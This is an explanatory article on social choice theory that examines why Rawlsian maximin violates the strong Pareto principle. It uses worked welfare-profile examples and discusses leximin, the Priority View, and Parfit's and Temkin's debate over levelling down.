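# Rawlsian maximin and the strong Pareto principle: when one person's gain does not count as a social improvement

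## What do maximin and the strong Pareto principle say?

Maximin is a rule that ranks states of society solely by the welfare of whoever is worst off in each. Economists often require such rankings to satisfy the strong Pareto principle, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, under which society is strictly better off if at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. Both belong to social choice theory, the study of how to get from the welfare of individuals to a judgment about a whole society. Maximin is known mainly through the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

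Maximin and the strong Pareto principle can conflict even with only two people. Suppose Ann and Bob have welfare levels (1, 5) in one state and (1, 9) in another. Under maximin the two states are equally good, because the lowest level is 1 in both. Under strong Pareto the second is better, because Bob gains four units and Ann loses nothing.

### Profiles, orderings and conditions

A welfare profile, such as (1, 5), lists one number for each person, and a higher number means that the person is better off. The numbers can measure different things. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, use "utility" and "well-being" as synonyms and call for a broad notion, so that liberty and autonomy count through what they add to people's lives. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, prefer the neutral word "evaluation",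 since the same mathematics works if the numbers stand for, say, life expectancy.

A social welfare ordering ranks all possible profiles from better to worse, allowing ties. It must be complete, meaning that it compares every two profiles, even a pair like (2, 8) and (3, 4) in which one person gains and the other loses. It must also be transitive, so if (3, 4) is at least as good as (2, 8), and (2, 8) is at least as good as (1, 9), then (3, 4) is at least as good as (1, 9).

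Maximin meets both demands because it ranks profiles by a single number, their smallest entry, and numbers can always be ordered. Profile x is at least as good as profile y exactly when min xᵢ ≥ min yᵢ, so (3, 4) is better than (2, 100). The name is short for "the maximum of the minima". D'Aspremont and Gevers credit the idea to the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, writing in 1966, as well as to Rawls.

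Five conditions on orderings matter for the quarrel between maximin and strong Pareto.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | If everyone is strictly better off, society is strictly better off | (2, 6) is better than (1, 5) |
| Strong Pareto | If nobody is worse off and someone is better off, society is strictly better off; if everyone is equally well off, the states are equally good | (1, 9) is better than (1, 5) |
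| Pareto indifference | If everyone is equally well off in two states, the states are equally good | Two states that both yield (1, 5) tie, whatever else differs between them |
| Monotonicity | If nobody is worse off, society is at least as well off | (1, 9) is at least as good as (1, 5) |
| Anonymity | Exchanging welfare levels between people makes no difference | (1, 5) and (5, 1) tie |

These definitions are standard. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms* (2026) uses monotonicity and the two Pareto principles in the same form for infinite streams of welfare. Statements of strong Pareto differ slightly in whether they include the second clause. Blackorby and Bossert omit it and treat Pareto indifference separately, whereas d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) include it in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*.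 The difference doesn't matter for bare profiles, since any profile is exactly as good as itself.

Strong Pareto implies both weak Pareto and monotonicity, but the two together do not imply strong Pareto. Maximin is a counterexample, since it satisfies everything in the table except strong Pareto. Because maximin satisfies monotonicity, Bob's rise from 5 to 9 never makes a state worse. A rule that ranked (1, 5) above (1, 9) because the gap between Ann and Bob is smaller would be a different and more extreme kind of egalitarianism. Both sides accept that Bob's gain does not make the state worse, and they disagree only about whether it must make the state better.

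Anonymity and strong Pareto together can rank distributions that neither Pareto principle can rank alone. For example, Ann does better in (5, 1) than in (2, 5), while Bob does worse, so neither Pareto principle ranks the two. But (2, 5) is better than (1, 5) by strong Pareto, and (1, 5) ties with (5, 1) by anonymity, so (2, 5) is better than (5, 1) by transitivity. Maximin also ranks (2, 5) above (5, 1), because the worst-off person has 2 rather than 1.

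Pareto indifference makes it possible to compare lists of people's welfare levels, or welfare profiles, instead of whole societies. Blackorby and Bossert defend it with an idea from the philosopher Robert Goodin: if one state is better than another, it should be better for at least one person, or else society risks "empty gestures" that benefit nobody. They also report a theorem for cases where there are at least three possible states, the ranking method must work for every conceivable assignment of welfare levels to them, and the ranking of any two states depends only on people's welfare in those two. Under these conditions, Pareto indifference holds if and only if a single ordering of welfare profiles determines every social ranking. This position, on which welfare is the only information that counts, is called welfarism. Maximin as economists use it is welfarist, but Rawls's own principle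 is not.

### What one must know to apply maximin

To apply maximin, a planner has to compare welfare levels to find who is worst off in each state and in which state that lowest level is higher. The planner does not need to compare welfare differences, meaning how much people gain or lose. To apply utilitarianism, which ranks states by the sum of welfare, the planner has to compare the size of one person's gain with the size of another's loss, but does not need to know which of them is better off.

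We can test this by changing the welfare scale and seeing which verdicts stay the same. Suppose state X has the welfare profile (3, 4) and state Y has (1, 9).

| Scale | X | Y | Minimum, X against Y | Sum, X against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) | (1, 9) | 3 against 1 | 7 against 10 |
| Everyone's scale stretched alike: 1, 3, 4, 9 become 1, 6, 7, 10 | (6, 7) | (1, 10) | 6 against 1 | 13 against 11 |
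| Five units added to Ann's scale only | (8, 4) | (6, 9) | 4 against 6 | 12 against 15 |

The common stretch preserves every comparison of welfare levels, within and between persons, but changes the distances between them. Maximin still favours X, but the utilitarian verdict changes from Y to X. Moving Ann's zero point preserves the size of every gain and loss but changes who is better off than whom. In that case the utilitarian verdict is still Y, and maximin's verdict changes from X to Y.

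D'Aspremont and Gevers turn the two tests into axioms. The first, which they call coordinality, requires the social ranking to stay the same when every level uᵢ becomes φ(uᵢ), for a single strictly increasing function φ. The second requires it to stay the same when every uᵢ becomes αᵢ + βuᵢ, with a separate constant αᵢ for each person and one positive β for all. Maximin passes the first test and utilitarianism the second. D'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that this makes maximin cheaper to apply, because they judge differences in the cost of information to be "illusory" once comparisons between people are admissible at all.

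A planner who accepts anonymity and weak Pareto cannot do without comparisons between people. Blackorby and Bossert state this as a version of Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem: no ordering satisfies both conditions if stretching each person's scale independently must leave the ranking unchanged. Take two people, Ann and Bob, with Ann's welfare listed first. By anonymity, (1, 2) ties with (2, 1). Suppose we stretch Ann's scale so that 1 stays at 1 and 2 becomes 4, and Bob's so that 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 3. The tie must remain, so (1, 3) ties with (4, 2). By anonymity again, (4, 2) ties with (2, 4), so (1, 3) ties with (2, 4). But both people are better off in (2, 4), so weak Pareto ranks it strictly higher, which is a contradiction.

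So applying maximin requires more information than each person's own ranking of states. This is clearest when the worst-off person differs between states. To rank (3, 4) against (5, 2), the planner must compare Ann's 3 in the first state with Bob's 2 in the second, which is a comparison across both persons and states.

### The difference principle is not quite maximin

Economists commonly treat maximin as Rawls's view. Arrow's *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973) describes Rawls's standard as "maximizing the welfare at its minimum level" and writes it as maximizing min uᵢ. Rawls called it the difference principle. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, a revised edition of the 1971 book), he says inequalities must be "to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged". This principle differs from a ranking of welfare profiles in several ways.

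One difference between Rawls's principle and welfare maximin is what the numbers stand for. Rawls compares people by an index of primary social goods, the things a rational person wants whatever else he or she wants: rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. He does not count the satisfaction people get from these goods. If Ann and Bob have the same liberties and the same income, but Bob has expensive tastes and is miserable, Bob is worse off than Ann under welfare maximin but not on Rawls's index. Rawls also assumes that everybody's physical needs and mental capacities lie within the normal range. The economist Amartya Sen objected that people differ in how well they can turn goods into the things they want to do and be, some because of handicaps for which they are not accountable. This is an objection to Rawls's index, not to welfare maximin, which compares people by their welfare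 instead of their goods.

Rawls also identifies the "least advantaged" by social position, not by how individual lives turn out. His principle concerns the life prospects of representative persons, each standing for one position. He suggests two rough ways to define the bottom group: everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone below half the median. He concedes that any such line is somewhat arbitrary. Whether we compare positions or individuals can change the verdict on a reform. Suppose the lives of unskilled workers turn out at anything from 2 to 18, with an average prospect of 10, and a reform raises the average to 12 but lowers the single worst life from 2 to 1. The reform is an improvement if we compare representative prospects, but a change for the worse if we apply maximin to individuals.

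The scope differs as well. Rawls meant the principle for the basic structure of society, the major institutions that assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. It does not cover an official sharing out supplies among needy people she knows by name, and Rawls warns that intuitions about her case may be a poor guide to designing institutions. Arrow noticed this restriction too. Maximin as an ordering of profiles has no such limit, and it applies equally to a tax code or the division of a cake.

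Finally, Rawls applies the difference principle only to arrangements that satisfy two prior principles, equal basic liberties first and then fair equality of opportunity. Among those arrangements, he judges by the prospects of the least advantaged. A reform that raised the incomes of the poorest by taking away their vote would violate equal basic liberties, so Rawls would reject it. Welfare maximin would accept it if the worst-off person ended up better off overall. Rawls is therefore not a welfarist, because on his view two societies with identical welfare profiles need not be equally just if one of them denies some citizens the vote.

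The pair (1, 5) and (1, 9) therefore bears on Rawls only if the entries are the prospects of two social positions, measured in primary goods, and the two societies are equal in liberty and opportunity. The formal problem then carries over, since the indifference curves that Rawls draws for two representative persons are the right-angled curves of maximin. He was aware of this problem and mentions a lexical version of his principle that breaks such ties.

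### Two things called maximin

Before it was applied to social justice, the word "maximin" was used in decision theory for a rule about how a single person should choose without knowing how things will turn out. The rule is to choose the option whose worst possible result is best. Arrow traces it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Rawls illustrates it with a table of gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars.

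| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Third | −5 | 6 | 8 |

The rule picks the third decision because its worst case, a loss of 500 dollars, is the mildest of the three. This choice is cautious, since if the three circumstances were equally likely, the third decision would bring 300 dollars on average and either of the others about 433.

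The rule uses the same arithmetic as the ranking of welfare profiles and has the same weakness over ties. Someone who follows it is indifferent between a bet that pays 1 or 5 and another that pays 1 or 9 in the same circumstances. But only one column of the table will come true, and all the gains and losses fall on the chooser, whereas each entry in a welfare profile is the welfare of an actual person.

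The two meanings are confused because of how Rawls argued. He asked which principles people would agree to in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their own place in society, and he called it useful "as a heuristic device" to think of his principles as the maximin solution to that problem. He wrote that the decision rule is plausible only when the chooser has no good estimate of the probabilities, cares little for gains above the minimum the rule guarantees, and faces intolerable outcomes under the alternatives. He thought the original position had these features to a high degree.

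Many readers thought Rawls's whole theory rested on the maximin decision rule. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, regrets that Rawls used the rule in the original position and argues that people there would maximize expected utility, which leads to a form of utilitarianism. *A Theory of Justice* gives some ground for this reading, but even the critical paper *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* accepts that Rawls does not require the parties to rely on the rule.

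Rawls (1974) replied in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that the equity criterion and the rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he set out to give reasons for the first that do not depend on the second. One argument in *A Theory of Justice* already has roughly that form, since it involves no gamble. If people start from an equal division of social goods and will move away from it only on terms acceptable to all, those who would gain least have something like a veto, so only inequalities they can accept remain.

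The distinction matters for judging objections, because a person can reject the decision rule and accept the distributive principle, or the reverse. Someone may find the decision rule absurdly timid, as Harsanyi does, and still hold that society should give priority to its worst-off members. Someone who plays safe with their own money may be a utilitarian about everyone's welfare. Rawls wanted to keep the name "maximin criterion" for the decision rule, partly so that nobody would think his case for the difference principle depended on an extreme fear of risk. But Shenoy and Martin list several places, in 1974 and again in 1978, where he himself describes the difference principle as a maximin principle, and economists still use the label for the distributive standard.

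## Why can one person's gain leave maximin unmoved?

When one person gains and nobody else's welfare changes, maximin ranks the new state higher only if that person was the sole worst-off member of society. Anyone else's gain leaves the lowest welfare level unchanged.

### Which gains register

To prove this, let a be any one person's welfare before the gain, d the size of the gain, and m the lowest welfare among everyone else. The lowest welfare in the society is min(a, m) before the gain and min(a + d, m) after it.

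- If a is at least as high as m, both minima equal m. The two states tie, however large d is.
- If a is lower than m, the minimum before the gain is a. Afterwards it is either a + d or m, whichever is smaller, and both are higher than a. The new state is strictly better.

The second case holds only if she is worse off than everyone else. We can check this on two profiles for Ann, Bob and a third person, Carol.

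| Before | Who gains | After | Minimum before and after | Verdict of maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5, 9) | Ann, 2 units | (3, 5, 9) | 1, 3 | Better |
| (1, 5, 9) | Ann, 10 units | (11, 5, 9) | 1, 5 | Better |
| (1, 5, 9) | Bob, 10 units | (1, 15, 9) | 1, 1 | Tie |
| (1, 5, 9) | Carol, 10 units | (1, 5, 19) | 1, 1 | Tie |
| (1, 1, 9) | Ann, 10 units | (11, 1, 9) | 1, 1 | Tie |
| (1, 1, 9) | Bob, 10 units | (1, 11, 9) | 1, 1 | Tie |
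| (1, 1, 9) | Carol, 10 units | (1, 1, 19) | 1, 1 | Tie |
| (1, 1, 9) | Ann, 10 units, and Bob, 2 units | (11, 3, 9) | 1, 3 | Better |

Even Ann's gain in the second row counts only in part. She gains ten units, but the minimum rises by only four because Bob becomes the worst-off person once she passes him. Maximin ranks (5, 5, 9) and (11, 5, 9) equally, so the last six units of her gain make no difference to the ranking.

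The profile (1, 1, 9) shows that gains for the worst off, like gains for the rich, can leave the minimum unchanged. Ann is as badly off as anyone, but if only she gains, the minimum is still 1 because Bob remains there. If a thousand people are equally destitute and aid reaches 999 of them, maximin ranks the result equal to giving no aid. As long as nobody loses, the minimum rises exactly when every person on the lowest level gains.

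In a society of n people, strong Pareto requires a gain to any one person to count as a social improvement if no one else is affected. Under maximin, at most one person's gain counts, and if two or more people tie at the bottom, no single person's gain does. So in any society with at least two members, at every profile, there is at least one person whose gain maximin does not count as an improvement.

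Sen, in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), remarked that maximin "can violate even the Pareto principle". He must have meant the strong principle, since maximin satisfies the weak one. He added that the lexicographic version of maximin, which compares the second worst-off people when the worst-off are equally well off, does not violate it. Boyer (2024), in *On The Univocity of Rawls's Difference Principle*, traces that version to a note in Sen's 1970 book, reissued in an expanded edition as *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (2017). Rawls also cites a note in the 1970 book for it. Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, dates the two men's discussions of each other's work to 1968, when they taught a course on social justice at Harvard with Arrow, and quotes Sen's recollection that Rawls read his manuscript from beginning to end.

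### What maximin still respects

Maximin does satisfy weak Pareto. Suppose everyone is strictly better off in state Y than in state X, and let Bob be the worst-off person in Y. Bob's welfare in Y is higher than his welfare in X, which is at least as high as the minimum in X, so Y has the higher minimum. This argument requires a worst-off person in Y. A finite population always has one, but an infinite population may have no lowest welfare level, and then even weak Pareto can fail.

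Replacing "higher" with "at least as high" in the same argument proves monotonicity, meaning that the minimum cannot fall if nobody is worse off in Y. Pareto indifference holds because two states with the same profile have the same minimum.

Maximin therefore never ranks a state lower because someone has gained, though it can fail to rank it higher. D'Aspremont and Gevers begin their definition by requiring that one state be strictly better than another whenever its minimum is higher. This requirement does not rank states with equal minima, and they describe two ways to extend it to a complete ordering. Maximin treats all states with the same minimum as equally good, whereas leximin, the lexicographic version, also compares the people above the minimum. The two rules agree whenever the minima differ, so maximin violates strong Pareto only in how it ranks states with equal minima.

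A textbook chapter, *Social Welfare Orderings*, places maximin in a family of rules called positional dictatorships. Under such a rule, the welfare level at one fixed rank, such as the lowest, the middle or the highest, determines every comparison. All these rules satisfy weak Pareto, because if everyone gains, the level at every rank rises. None satisfies strong Pareto, because someone away from the deciding rank can gain without changing the level at that rank. For example, maximax ranks states by the welfare of the best-off person, so (1, 5, 9) ties with (8, 5, 9), even though Ann is seven units better off in the second state and nobody is worse off. The violation therefore comes from letting one rank decide, not from concern for the worst-off.

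### The L-shaped curves

On a graph with Ann's welfare on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis, the profiles that maximin ranks equal to (1, 5) form an L. These are the profiles whose lowest entry is 1. Those with Ann at 1 and Bob at 1 or more form a vertical line running up from (1, 1), and those with Bob at 1 and Ann at 1 or more form a horizontal line running right from the same point. The corner of the L is on the 45° line, where Ann and Bob are equally well off. The profiles with a minimum of 2 form another L, further up and to the right.

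On the vertical arm, Ann is the sole worst-off person. If Bob gains, the profile moves up the arm and stays on the same curve, but if Ann gains, it moves to a higher curve. On the horizontal arm the roles are reversed. At the corner both are worst off, and both must gain to reach a higher curve. Rawls says of these curves that improving either person's situation is no gain under the difference principle "unless the other gains also". This is true at the corner, but on the arms a gain to the worse-off person is enough.

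Boyer compares maximin's curves with those of perfectly complementary goods, which have the same shape. These goods are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Someone with one left shoe and five right shoes has one pair, and four more right shoes don't make a second pair.

Under strong Pareto the curves must slope downwards. If Bob gains, society is better off, so the only way back to the original level of social welfare is for Ann to lose something. *Social Welfare Orderings* gives a formula that connects such curves to maximin's. If all welfare levels are positive and everyone has equal weight, it ranks states by the sum over all people of

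u^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ),

where u is a person's welfare and ρ is a number, zero or higher, that controls how fast the value of extra welfare falls as a person becomes better off. If ρ is 0, this is the utilitarian sum. As ρ approaches 1, the ranking becomes the one given by the product of everyone's welfare, and as ρ grows without limit it becomes maximin.

Suppose we start from (1, 5) and raise Bob to 9. We can use the formula to measure how much this gain is worth by finding how large a gain to Ann, with Bob still at 5, would be just as good for society.

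| Value of ρ | Gain to Ann that is as good as Bob's four units |
|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 4 |
| 1 (product) | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 0.00036 |
| No limit (maximin) | 0 |

For every finite ρ, Bob's gain has some value, so strong Pareto holds. That value reaches zero only in the limit as ρ goes to infinity. An indifference curve for ρ = 5 looks almost like an L, but its arms slope slightly, so (1, 9) still ranks above (1, 5).

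### Failing to rank and failing to choose

Maximin's failure to rank one option above another can lead to a bad choice even when a planner needs only to pick the best option, as is often the case. Suppose the options for Ann, Bob and Carol are (10, 10, 10) and (10, 30, 40). Both have a minimum of 10, so maximin permits either. A planner who picks the first has followed the rule correctly but has forgone 20 more units for Bob and 30 more for Carol, which could have been provided without reducing Ann's share.

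If the planner also has a third option, (11, 12, 13), maximin selects only that one, because its minimum, 11, is the highest. The first two options still tie, so the ranking still violates strong Pareto, but the tie doesn't affect the planner's choice.

The third option is also Pareto efficient, which means that no other available option is better for someone and worse for nobody. Every unique maximin choice is Pareto efficient. Suppose X is the only maximin choice and another option Y is better than X for someone and worse for nobody. By monotonicity, the minimum in Y is at least as high as the minimum in X. Since X has the highest minimum available, Y must have it too. Y is then also a maximin choice, which contradicts the assumption.

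If several options share the highest minimum, some may be inefficient, but in a finite set at least one is always efficient. From any inefficient maximin choice, the planner can move to an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. By the argument just given, that option is also a maximin choice. The planner can repeat this step as long as the current option is inefficient. No move reverses an earlier gain, so the planner never returns to an earlier option, and in a finite set the moves must end. They end at an efficient maximin choice. In the example, this takes one step, from (10, 10, 10) to (10, 30, 40).

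When the set of options is infinite, there may be no maximin choice that is also efficient. Suppose Ann always has 1 and Bob can have any level from 1 up to, but not including, 9. Every option is a maximin choice, but none is efficient, because Bob could always have a little more.

Boyer analyses a case in which the worse-off class at first gains along with the better-off class, then neither gains nor loses as the better-off pull ahead, and finally loses.

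| Option | Worse-off class | Better-off class | Maximin choice? | Pareto efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | No | No |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 12 | No | Yes |

Boyer draws options 2 to 4 as a flat stretch on a curve. All three are weakly efficient, meaning no available option makes both classes better off. Maximin choices are weakly efficient in general, because an option better for everyone would have a higher minimum. Only option 4, at the end of the stretch, is fully efficient.

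Rawls says that when the difference principle is fully satisfied, nobody can become better off without making the least advantaged worse off. That holds at option 4, but at option 2 the better-off class could gain four units without making the other class worse off. Rawls can make the claim because he assumes that the curve has no flat stretches, which makes the maximin choice unique.

Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, argue that with two classes, maximin selects the same distribution as a rule that keeps only the efficient distributions and then picks the most equal of them. This equivalence also holds when the curve has a single peak. In the table, the rule that puts efficiency first selects only option 4, where the gap between the classes is 7 instead of 10, while maximin also permits options 2 and 3. Shenoy and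 Martin acknowledge in a note that the maximin choice may not be unique, and for that case they cite the lexical version of the principle, which also selects option 4.

How often maximin's failure to satisfy strong Pareto affects choices depends on the other options available. This failure is clearest when a planner can only accept or reject a single reform. If the reform helps some people, harms nobody and leaves at least one of the worst-off where they were, both options have the same minimum, so maximin permits the planner to reject the reform.

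### How the ties add up

Maximin's ties are exact, so a tie does not mean that the difference is too small to matter. Because the ordering is transitive, any number of ties can be chained together. Suppose we start from (10, 30, 40) and take one unit from Carol. The result, (10, 30, 39), ties with the original. After thirty such steps Carol is at 10, and after another twenty, taken from Bob, he is too. Every step is a tie, so by transitivity (10, 30, 40) ties with (10, 10, 10). If each tie had stood for a small loss, the fifty losses would have added up to a larger one, and the first and last profiles would not tie.

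Maximin ranks any profile equally with one in which everybody has the minimum. Suppose that in a society of a million people, one person has 1 unit of welfare and each of the others has 100. Maximin ranks this society equally with one in which all million people have 1, even though total welfare is almost 99 million units higher in the first.

Maximin stops being indifferent to Carol's losses once they lower the minimum. If someone took one more unit from her after the fiftieth step, the profile would be (10, 10, 9), which is strictly worse under maximin than all the earlier ones. Maximin thus protects each person's welfare only up to the level of the worst-off.

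The ties can also add up over time. Suppose a planner faces the fifty steps as separate decisions, each between leaving things as they are and destroying one unit. Maximin permits destruction every time, so the planner can go from (10, 30, 40) to (10, 10, 10) without breaking the rule. Maximin also permits reversing these steps but never requires it.

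## Is it a defect to ignore such a gain?

Suppose Ann and Bob each have 1 unit of welfare, and Bob can rise to 9 without affecting Ann. Some egalitarians think this change makes society worse, because Ann and Bob are no longer equal. Under maximin it makes no difference, because the minimum is still 1. Under strong Pareto it makes society better, because Bob gains and nobody loses.

With two people, a single formula can produce all three verdicts. Add the welfare levels a and b, and subtract c times the gap between them:

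W = a + b − c|a − b|

The number c is the price that society puts on a unit of inequality.

| Price c | W at (1, 1) | W at (1, 9) | Verdict on Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | Better |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | No difference |
| 1.5 | 2 | −2 | Worse |

When c is 1, W is twice the lower of the two levels, so the formula ranks two-person profiles as maximin does. Maximin for two people is therefore equivalent to holding that each unit Bob gains above Ann's level does as much harm through inequality as it does good for Bob. Strong Pareto holds if c is lower than 1, but if c is higher than 1, a state can get worse even though everyone gains. With c at 1.5, for example, the move from (1, 1) to (2, 9) lowers W from 2 to 0.5.

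It would be a strange coincidence if the right weight on inequality were exactly 1. In larger societies the interpretation also depends on an odd measure of inequality. Suppose four people have (1, 2, 100, 100) and Bob, the second of them, rises from 2 to 50. Total welfare rises by 48, and inequality, measured as the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people, falls from 395 to 347. The move is then an improvement whatever weight we give inequality, yet maximin ranks the two states equally. We recover maximin only if we measure inequality solely by each person's lead over the worst-off person, which ignores the gap between Bob and the two people at 100. Few egalitarians would accept this as a full account of inequality, so a defender of maximin needs some other reason for ignoring Bob's gain.

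### Why the gain should count

The most familiar argument for strong Pareto is that violating it is wasteful. If a change makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, refusing it gives up an increase in something good without sparing anyone a loss. Hockett (2008) states this argument clearly in *Pareto versus Welfare* before criticising how economists use the principle.

Another argument is based on who could complain. If an official refuses the change, Bob can ask why he has to stay at 1, and the official cannot name anyone his gain would have harmed. If the official allows it, Ann can ask why she got nothing, and the official can answer that no available option would have helped her. If one had, maximin would have favoured it.

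Giving priority to the worst-off is also different from giving no weight to anyone else. Priority matters when interests conflict, and Ann's and Bob's do not conflict here. Someone could hold that no benefit to Bob, however large, would justify the smallest loss to Ann, and still think that his benefit counts when she loses nothing. So the usual sympathy for the worst-off supports maximin's verdict that (2, 3) is better than (1, 9), but not its verdict that (1, 9) and (1, 1) are equally good.

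In his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a view of this kind, the "Priority View", which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares the worse-off to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. Likewise, a benefit to a badly off person matters just as much if nobody else is better off. On this view, Bob's gain from 1 to 9 therefore counts, although each further unit counts for less than the one before.

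Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, argues that the Priority View cannot conflict with the Principle of Personal Good, which is strong Pareto applied to acts. If one act is better for some people and worse for nobody, only that act benefits anyone, so it must produce the greater weighted sum of benefits, whatever positive weights we use. Maximin gives Bob's benefit no weight, so it is not a version of the Priority View. In cases like (1, 1) and (1, 9), Parfit finds three verdicts in Rawls's text: that the second state is worse, equally good, or better. He says that Rawls could not hold a version of the Priority View if he accepted either of the first two, but concludes that Rawls's true view is the third.

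Finally, a tie gives a planner poor guidance. If two options are equally good, the slightest further reason is enough to decide between them. Suppose that refusing Bob's gain would make the tax code one page shorter. A planner who cares a little about short tax codes, and otherwise follows maximin, would refuse it, and Bob would miss out on eight units of welfare. Maximin only permits this refusal, but that doesn't help a planner who wants to know whether Bob's gain is a reason to act, because under maximin it is not.

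A common worry is that gains to the better-off are not harmless. Inequality can cause conflict and envy, put some people in the power of others and, in an example Parfit takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, weaken the self-respect of those who have less. If Bob's new wealth lets him push Ann around, the comparison may really be between (1, 1) and (0.5, 9). Maximin then ranks the change as worse, and strong Pareto doesn't apply, because Ann has lost. So this worry doesn't count against strong Pareto, which compares people's welfare after all such effects. But it does mean that cases where one person gains and nobody loses are rarer in practice than in theory. Even if one person's income rises and everyone else's stays the same, someone may still be worse off.

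### Is inequality bad in itself?

To remove these effects, Parfit imagines a world in which two halves of humanity don't know of each other's existence, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. In one state, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. Many people think the equal state is better, even though average welfare is lower, and they cannot appeal to envy or domination to explain why. One explanation is that inequality is bad in itself, a view Parfit calls Telic Egalitarianism. Another is the Priority View, on which the 40 units that the worse-off half gain outweigh the 60 that the better-off half lose.

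Hardly anyone thinks that only equality matters. Parfit's pluralist egalitarians also care about how well off people are, and he compares three states to show how the two concerns interact. In the first, everyone is at 150. In the second, half are at 199 and half at 200. In the third, half are at 101 and half at 200. Most pluralists would rank the second above the first, because welfare is much higher and there is only slightly less equality. They would rank the third below the first, because average welfare is only slightly higher and there is much less equality.

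Parfit's best-known argument against Telic Egalitarianism is the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be in one way an improvement, however it comes about. Suppose half of a population can see and the other half are blind. If the sighted lost their eyes and the blind gained nothing, there would be less inequality. A Telic Egalitarian who thinks natural inequalities are bad has to accept that this would be in one way better, which many people find impossible to believe.

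The disagreement is about whether there is anything good at all in levelling down. Pluralists can agree that blinding people would be terrible and would make the outcome much worse overall. But *Giving Up Levelling Down* (Brown 2003) points out that denying that levelling down could ever be an improvement overall does not free egalitarians from finding some value in it. Some egalitarians accept that it has some value. Parfit quotes Christopher Ake, who thought that if someone comes into sudden good fortune, it would strictly speaking be just to impose burdens on him until equality returned, though other values override that claim of justice.

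How far an egalitarian must reject strong Pareto depends on how much weight they give to equality. Parfit distinguishes Strong Egalitarians, who think a loss of equality can make an outcome worse overall even if nobody is worse off, from Moderates, who think the benefits always outweigh the loss in such cases. The Strong view conflicts with strong Pareto and also with monotonicity, which maximin satisfies. Some Strong Egalitarians also accept that an outcome that is better for everyone can be worse overall, which violates weak Pareto too.

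Parfit argues that when inequality grows without making anyone worse off, the gains grow with it. This is his answer to the suspicion that the Moderate view is trivial because the value of equality never seems to outweigh the gains.

| State | Gain over everyone at 100 | Moderate verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Half at 100, half at 101 | 1 for half the people | Better |
| Half at 100, half at 110 | 10 for half the people | Better |
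| Half at 100, half at 200 | 100 for half the people | Better |
| Half at 70, half at 200 | 100 for half, and a loss of 30 for the other half | May be worse |

A Moderate can reject the change in the last row for the sake of equality, even though the winners gain more than three times as much as the losers lose. But a Moderate never rejects a change that harms nobody on those grounds. The formula with c at 0.5 is a simple Moderate ranking for two people. Thinking that inequality is bad in itself is therefore not a sufficient reason to reject strong Pareto. One must also think it bad enough to cancel all of someone else's benefit.

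### Temkin's reply

The philosopher Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everybody is. He thinks the Levelling Down Objection gets most of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation cannot be worse (or better) than another if there is no one for whom it is worse (or better). To support the objection, the Slogan must mean that a situation that is worse for no one cannot be worse *in any respect*, because pluralist egalitarians already agree that levelling down is worse overall.

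Temkin thinks the Slogan underlies much of economics and political philosophy, including the belief that it is irrational and wrong to pass up a Pareto improvement and the complaint that Rawls's difference principle blocks harmless gains to the better-off. If the Slogan were rejected, all these arguments would lose some of their appeal.

His main counterexample concerns desert. He thinks it would be bad if the evilest mass murderers fared better than the most benign saints, even if this was bad for none of them. Parfit objects that the comparison with the saints is too close to the point at issue, and asks instead whether the world would have been better if Hitler had suffered for his crimes without anyone else knowing. Parfit rejects retribution because he doubts that anyone has the kind of free will it seems to require. He doesn't think it is enough to object that Hitler's suffering would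 have been good for no one. If that objection isn't enough to reject retribution, it isn't obvious why it should be enough to reject equality.

Temkin also uses Parfit's Non-Identity Problem. A policy that leaves future people with poor lives may also change which people are born, so that nobody who ever lives is worse off because of it, yet the policy seems bad. This example bears less on maximin and strong Pareto as rankings of welfare profiles, because those profiles always list the same people.

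The philosopher Marc Ramsay defends the Slogan. He argues that it doesn't threaten freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights, as Temkin supposes, because all of these can be understood as good for people, though equality of outcome cannot. Parfit's later answer seems stronger. In 2012 he wrote that his objection doesn't need the Slogan at all. One can accept that deserved punishment or a kept promise makes an outcome better in one way without benefiting anyone, and still be unable to believe this of a disaster that leaves everybody equally badly off. Parfit nevertheless describes the Levelling Down Objection as forceful but not decisive, and thinks it isn't absurd to accept that such a disaster makes the outcome better in one way.

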